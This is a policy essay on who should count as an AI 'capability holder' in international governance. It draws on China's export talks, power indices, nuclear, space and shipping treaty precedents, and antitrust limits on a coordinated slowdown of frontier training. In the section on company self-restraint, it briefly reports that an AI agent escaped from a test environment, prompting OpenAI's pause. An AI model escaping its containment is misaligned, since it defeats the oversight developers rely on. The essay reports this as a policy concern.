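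The export draft is a good test because officials were discussing much tougher options a few months earlier. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks that began in June, led by the commerce ministry. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) reports that officials were consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the talks covered possible limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

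The companies got most of what they would have wanted. They can sell API access without a licence, and the licence they need to publish weights is granted automatically. The ministry's spokesperson said that officials had listened to the main companies before drafting the rules. That suggests bargaining, but the government also had its own reasons to be lenient, since open models win Chinese technology users abroad. People outside the talks cannot tell how much the companies changed officials' minds.

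Something similar happened with the CAC's first rules for generative AI. The draft of April 2023 required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate and to retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final version, in July, required only "effective measures" to improve the data, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted models not offered to the public. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who traced the history of these rules, found that academics, companies and rival agencies helped shape them.

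Companies have had less success with chips. Most of their approved H200s are still outside the mainland, and renting foreign data centres lets them get around the government's policy without changing it.

The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang gives a more convincing account than one of simple command. In *High Wire* (2024), she describes leaders who set broad goals, agencies that compete to carry them out, and companies that lobby in between. In her account, regulation stays loose for years while the leaders want growth, then suddenly becomes harsh. Ant Group, the financial company linked to Alibaba, fits this pattern. In October 2020, Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech. Ten days later, regulators halted Ant's share sale two days before trading was due to start. The sale would have raised over $34 billion.

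So Segal is right that the Party would win an open fight with companies, but it doesn't dictate every rule, and companies can influence those its leaders haven't already decided. His claim that a stable relationship between companies and the state gives China an advantage is harder to accept, because the crackdown that began with Ant wiped out more than $1 trillion of Chinese technology companies' market value.

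### Speed and the courts

The Chinese government isn't always faster than the American one. It took about four months to prohibit the Manus purchase, and Meta and Manus needed more than three months to undo the deal. The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market in one evening. Both governments move quickly when an agency already has the necessary power and can act on a single company. China sometimes moves quickly with general rules too. Its registration duty for AI exports applied immediately, while the American rule on remote access to chips gave existing data centres 90 days.

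The difference in court is much larger. Chinese companies may sue government agencies, and plaintiffs sometimes win against local ones. But under the Foreign Investment Law of 2019, a security decision on a foreign investment is final, so Meta and Manus could not challenge theirs in court. Companies rarely sue even when they can, because they will need the same regulators' approval again. When China's competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021, the company accepted the penalty and publicly thanked the government for its regulation.

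American courts also leave many security decisions alone. They can't review a president's order to block a foreign acquisition, and Congress has made export controls hard to challenge. But in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond before the president made it sell its wind farms. Anthropic lost in the same court in 2026 but won in California. Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, persuaded an American judge in March 2021 to suspend its listing as a military company, and the Pentagon took it off the list two months later.

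## Should "capability holder" mean the builder or the state that can stop it?

Lawsuits show who wins when a developer and a government disagree, but not how much each needs the other. In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure this. They imagined the members of a committee joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, exactly one member turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it, and they called that member pivotal. A member's score on the Shapley-Shubik index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal:

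index of member *i* = (orders in which *i* is pivotal) / *n*!

where *n* is the number of members and *n*! is the number of possible orders. The UN Security Council had eleven members at the time, five of them with a veto. By this measure those five had 98.7% of the power.

Suppose that a frontier model needs permission from one state (S), chips from one supplier (C) and the work of either of two firms (A or B). The four can join in 24 orders:

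| Pivotal member | Orders | Index |
|---|---|---|
| State | CASB, ACSB, CBSA, BCSA, CABS, CBAS, ACBS, ABCS, BCAS, BACS | 10/24 = 5/12 |
| Chip supplier | SACB, ASCB, SBCA, BSCA, SABC, SBAC, ASBC, ABSC, BSAC, BASC | 10/24 = 5/12 |
| Firm A | SCAB, CSAB | 2/24 = 1/12 |
| Firm B | SCBA, CSBA | 2/24 = 1/12 |

In the order CASB, for example, the supplier and firm A join first but don't have permission to train anything. The state then completes the coalition, and firm B adds nothing by joining last. The firms do all the training, but each scores only 1/12 because the other can take its place.

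Now suppose there is only one firm, and it can choose between two states. The firm scores 5/12, the supplier still has 5/12, and each state drops to 1/12. The scores changed only because the number of alternatives did, since the firm knows no more about AI than before and the states have the same laws.

With one state, one supplier and *m* interchangeable firms, each firm scores

2 / (*m* × (*m* + 1) × (*m* + 2))

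which is 1/3 for a single firm, 1/12 for two and 1/30 for three. Two firms that always refuse together count as one, so they share 1/3 instead of the 1/6 they have as competitors.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic looks more like the first case. The Pentagon found other developers, while Anthropic had no other state with enough chips to turn to. But the index treats substitutes as perfect, and the Pentagon needed seven months to switch. The index also measures who is needed rather than who has the skill. An irreplaceable electricity company would score as high as the state, though neither could train a model.

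### How treaties have defined holders

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. The five may keep their weapons for now but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members must accept inspections.

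This test is based on who built the weapon, and it is easy to apply because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide. Having weapons on its territory doesn't qualify a state. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with thousands of nuclear warheads but could not launch them independently, and in 1994 it joined the treaty as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Applying the test to AI would cause two problems. First, the American government made its own bombs, even if contractors ran some of the plants, but it hasn't made a frontier model, so under a literal reading OpenAI would be a capability holder and the United States would not. Second, a cut-off date would quickly become outdated. A list closed at the end of 2023 would probably have left out Moonshot, which was then less than a year old.

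The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, fills some of its 35 board seats using a test that can change with the technology. The outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", including the production of uranium and thorium. It adds the most advanced member from any region that the ten don't cover, and all the agency's members elect the rest. The board regularly designates India, although the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't count it as a nuclear-weapon state.

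The agency's original statute of 1956 went further and reserved two seats for smaller producers of nuclear raw materials, to be filled from among Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. This is probably the closest precedent for giving the Netherlands a seat because of ASML.

However, "most advanced" is open to argument. In 1977 the board gave Africa's designated seat to Egypt, although South Africa, then under apartheid, had the more advanced nuclear industry. There may have been good reasons to exclude South Africa, but they had little to do with how advanced its industry was.

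During negotiations over the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to let companies in. They compromised by letting companies operate in space and making states internationally responsible for what those companies do there. A company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. A 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage on the ground even if it wasn't at fault.

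Under a similar rule for AI, Australia could have taken its complaint about the Medicare breach to the US government as well as to OpenAI. The US government would then have had a financial reason to check how OpenAI isolates its agents. It would also have needed the power to authorise and supervise developers, but the June 2026 order on frontier models expressly didn't create a licensing system.

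### Ships under foreign flags

In shipping, the state whose law governs a vessel is often not the home of its owners. By the 1950s many American and Greek owners had registered their ships in Liberia and Panama, where taxes were low and rules were light. The International Court of Justice settled the resulting dispute over which states counted as "ship-owning nations" in *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960).

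The body that is now the International Maritime Organization had a safety committee with fourteen seats. Its convention gave at least eight of them to "the largest ship-owning nations". A list before its assembly in January 1959 ranked members' fleets by registered tonnage, with Liberia third and Panama eighth. The assembly voted on the countries one by one. It rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and gave seats to the countries ranked ninth and tenth.

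Britain argued that the ships had to really belong to the country, and that neither Liberia nor Panama could contribute much to maritime safety. The United States replied that the two had 15% of the world's active fleet between them and that expertise wasn't a separate condition. Norway suggested a correction:

national tonnage = registered tonnage − foreign-owned part + nationals' ships registered elsewhere

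By nine votes to five, the Court decided that the assembly had broken the convention. It rejected some states' argument that the word "elected" gave the assembly a free choice, because the convention said that at least eight members "shall be" the largest ship-owning nations, and every draft since 1946 was meant to guarantee those nations a majority. The drafts had said "selected" until the last few days, when the drafters changed the word without discussing it. The Court also rejected a separate test of interest in maritime safety, because having one of the eight largest fleets was itself such an interest.

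Other parts of the convention suggested measuring a fleet by its registered tonnage. The convention had come into force once enough states with large registered fleets joined, and members with more registered tonnage paid higher dues. Registered tonnage was also "practical, certain and capable of easy application", whereas tracing every shareholder's nationality would have been difficult. The Court added that the organisation could only recommend rules, so it needed the cooperation of the states with jurisdiction over most of the world's ships.

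The Court's president, Helge Klaestad, dissented. He read the article as requiring a country to have both an important interest in maritime safety and a large fleet. The organisation elected a new committee in 1961 that included Liberia and Panama, and since 1978 the committee has been open to every member.

The Court's reasoning supports counting the home state, since that state can turn an international rule into an order. But registration can be misleading in AI too. Manus was a Singapore company when Meta bought it, so a treaty based on registration would have treated Singapore as its home state, but it was the Chinese government that had the sale undone.

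A treaty could also allocate seats by computing power, the closest AI equivalent of shipping tonnage. It would then have to credit chips either to the state where they are located or to the state whose companies own them. Stargate UAE would add to the Emirati total under the first rule, while Norway's method would credit any American-owned chips there to the United States. There is no public register of chips like the one the Court could rely on for ships, so either rule would start with estimates.

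### Four definitions

Suppose that an international agreement forbids training a model beyond some level of capability until the developer has shown that its safeguards work. Who has a seat or a duty under it depends on the definition of "capability holder":

| | Builder | Home state | State with a chokepoint | Split status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No, the United States answers for it | No | Must report and allow inspections; can speak but not vote |
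| United States | No | Yes | Yes | Votes; must bind its developers |
| Netherlands | No | No | Yes, because of ASML | Votes on hardware rules; must control exports |
| Moonshot | Yes, if it is close enough to the frontier | No, China answers for it | No | As OpenAI, with extra duties before it releases weights |
| A ministry running Kimi K3.1 Pro | No | No | No | Must follow rules on use and security; no special vote |

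If only builders count, the parties to an agreement are the people who know what a limit would mean in practice and whether a model is near it, and they can start complying immediately. But OpenAI can't punish Anthropic for breaking the agreement, and neither can stop a new competitor from ignoring it. Somebody also has to decide how near the frontier a builder must be to count. A cut-off of 90 days behind the frontier would have admitted Moonshot when it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro but excluded Amazon when it released Ergo, although Amazon owns far more computing power.

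The home-state definition fits treaty law much better. The United States and China could both sign a treaty, pass laws and send inspectors. China could probably act sooner, since the US president may need Congress's approval to require licences for models. Both governments would depend heavily on what developers told them.

Other countries may like this definition less. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a Hudson Institute report, Fried describes the European reaction when the June directive took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A French government advisory council called the shutdown "the materialization of the kill switch". If only home states count as capability holders, Europeans would depend on the same two governments for access to the models and for the rules about them.

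If any state with a chokepoint counted as a capability holder, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would qualify. They could refuse to supply chipmaking machines, memory and chips, respectively, to a country that let its developers break the limit. Taiwan would be the hardest to include, since only about a dozen states recognise it and China would object to treating it as a state.

It is also hard to say where the list of chokepoints would end. Before Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine produced roughly half of the world's semiconductor-grade neon, a gas used in chipmaking lasers, and could have claimed a place on the list. Manufacturers then found other suppliers and used less neon, which made Ukraine replaceable in the index's terms.

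A split status gives each party the duties it can carry out. The United States and China would vote on the limit and enforce it. OpenAI and Moonshot would show inspectors their test results. The Dutch government would report sales of lithography machines, which inspectors could use to estimate how many chips a country might make. A ministry that only runs Kimi K3.1 Pro would have no duties related to training models, but it might have to secure its servers and report serious misuse.

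For a training limit, a split status looks like the best of the four options, because no single party can both understand a breach and stop it. But it is harder to negotiate, since every category needs a definition and every actor will want to be placed in one with more rights and fewer duties. It also doesn't settle how to treat states that have none of these powers but would suffer if a model caused a disaster. They also have a good claim to a vote, but it would rest on the harm they face rather than on capability.

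### Firms and states change each other's power

The definitions assume that firms and states have separate amounts of power, which isn't quite true. Singh and Reuel define power as one actor's ability to influence, constrain or enable the other. They then sort cases by who acts and whether the other gains or loses:

| | The other gains power | The other loses power |
|---|---|---|
| A firm acts | DeepSeek's models support Chinese government services and surveillance | Meta's platforms carry Russian interference in the 2016 US election |
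| A state acts | The second Trump administration loosens AI rules and promotes the Stargate data centres | The European Union regulates platforms and AI, with heavy fines |

Some of these examples are stronger than others. Meta didn't set out to help Russia, and Singh and Reuel admit that a company's intentions are hard to establish. Private companies were to provide most of Stargate's funding of up to $500 billion, so the government's contribution was partly publicity. Singh and Reuel also have no way to measure how much power anyone gained.

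They add that the effects can reverse over time, which complicates treaty duties. A company that helps a government watch its citizens strengthens that government at first, but the government may come to depend on the company.

Anthropic's relationship with the US government changed several times in just over a year. The company supplied models to classified networks, the Pentagon excluded it, and other agencies asked for its newest model. A legal status that depended on whether a developer was currently helping its government would have changed each time. The status would be more stable if it depended on things inspectors can check, such as training a model above a threshold or having the power to license one.

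### Should companies have seats?

*The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs article by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, makes the best-known case for including companies in AI governance. It argues that governments can't make workable rules without the companies that control AI, because officials lack the necessary knowledge and the technology changes too fast. It also calls for broad participation, because a single country or company outside the rules could undermine them. Suleyman had co-founded DeepMind and was running another AI company, Inflection, so he knew the problem well but also had a stake in whether companies were included.

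The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for giving companies a vote. Each member state sends two government delegates, one delegate for employers and one for workers, and all four vote separately. The employers' vote is more acceptable because workers have one too. In an AI organisation, it is less obvious who would balance OpenAI's vote, since the company's users, its staff and the people its models might harm want different things.

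Fried opposes giving a company a veto over the state, for three reasons. First, interpreting terms such as "weapon" and "human in the loop" requires political and legal judgement, which Fried would leave to legislatures, courts and military authorities. Second, if every supplier has its own restrictions, a military operation may comply with one company's policy and break another's. Third, a supplier could suspend its service in a crisis. The third reason is weak in Anthropic's case, because the company couldn't access Claude Gov after deployment, but the first two don't depend on a supplier being able to suspend its service.

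Pope Leo XIV made a similar argument in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about AI that the Vatican presented in May 2026. Fried quotes the pope's call for "discrediting the assumption that technical power automatically confers the right to govern". At the presentation, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah said that developers can't set the ethical limits of their systems alone, because competition and money influence what they build.

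Karpf (2026) is also mainly concerned with commercial interest. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* is his reply to an essay in which Amodei called for slower AI development. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down and still profit from a rule that makes it harder for rivals to catch up.

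These are good reasons to deny companies a vote, but not to exclude them from discussions. The International Telecommunication Union lets companies join its technical work, but only governments vote on its treaties. Company leaders already speak at the UN too. In September, Altman told the Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

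### What companies can settle alone

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed something close to the training limit above. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that AI labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same.

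Constantin points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs keep to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. The proposal leaves society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

A company can slow itself down without anyone's permission. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and the steps Anthropic was already taking. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic will also wait 14 days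 before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

These delays are useful but short, and a longer one would give competitors more time to catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the underlying problem in its title. Suppose two labs each choose to slow down or race, with these illustrative payoffs:

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
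|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Lab A does better by racing whatever lab B does (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1, although each would get 3 if neither raced. To change this, each lab needs to know what the other is doing and expect a penalty for cheating.

Companies can do quite a lot about the first part. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitting that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position. Anthropic then published its own figures.

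The two companies still disagree about using loss as a limit. Kaplan argues that a loss limit would cover only pretraining, that labs could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Two labs' loss figures can't always be compared directly, because loss is an average per token and labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 2,000. If one lab splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the first reports a loss of 2.0 (a perplexity of about 7.4) and the second reports 2.5 (about 12.2). The labs can fix this by using the same text and dividing total loss by its length in characters, but somebody has to check that neither lab trained its model on that text.

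Penalties are much harder for companies to arrange, partly because of antitrust law. Karpf mentions that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

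The subscribers will have trouble proving an agreement if public statements are all they have. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough by itself. Companies may also campaign together for a law, even one that would reduce competition between them.

An actual agreement between companies to hold back models would carry much more antitrust risk, even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful, and Congress had decided otherwise. A lab that promised its competitors not to release a better model would face a similar problem. Customers who win an antitrust case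 can recover three times their losses.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. Altman is right that some of it needn't, because careful labs can publish measurements, share information about attacks and compare safety methods under existing law. But labs can't safely agree on when to stop training without the kind of waiver Amodei wanted, and Altman's own November proposal seems to require such an agreement.

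Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A broad exemption would be risky because companies that may lawfully agree to delay their models could also use the delay to keep prices high or newcomers out. They would also gain influence over governments, like the two firms in the index that double their combined score by acting as one. Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

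Existing law may offer a narrower solution. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and supervised. Officials used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The president would have to determine that there is a threat to national defence, and nobody has tried to use the section to slow down a technology. But a government official would attend the companies' meetings and could make sure that they discussed safety and not prices.

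Many people inside the labs want the government involved. In July, more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, asked the government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI has also written that technical work inside individual labs will not be enough.

In a 2023 essay, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence altogether, since that would take something like global surveillance. Agreeing on a limit is less ambitious than a complete stop, but inspectors would still need to find any large training run that a developer or a government wanted to hide.

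Even a lawful American agreement wouldn't bind Moonshot or DeepSeek. If the four American companies in the lawsuit paused for six months and Chinese developers kept up their recent pace, the best open-weight models could well catch up with the best American models sold to the public. The American companies might accept that for a while if the danger seemed great enough. For a longer pause, they would need the Chinese government to stop its developers, and probably only another government could negotiate that.
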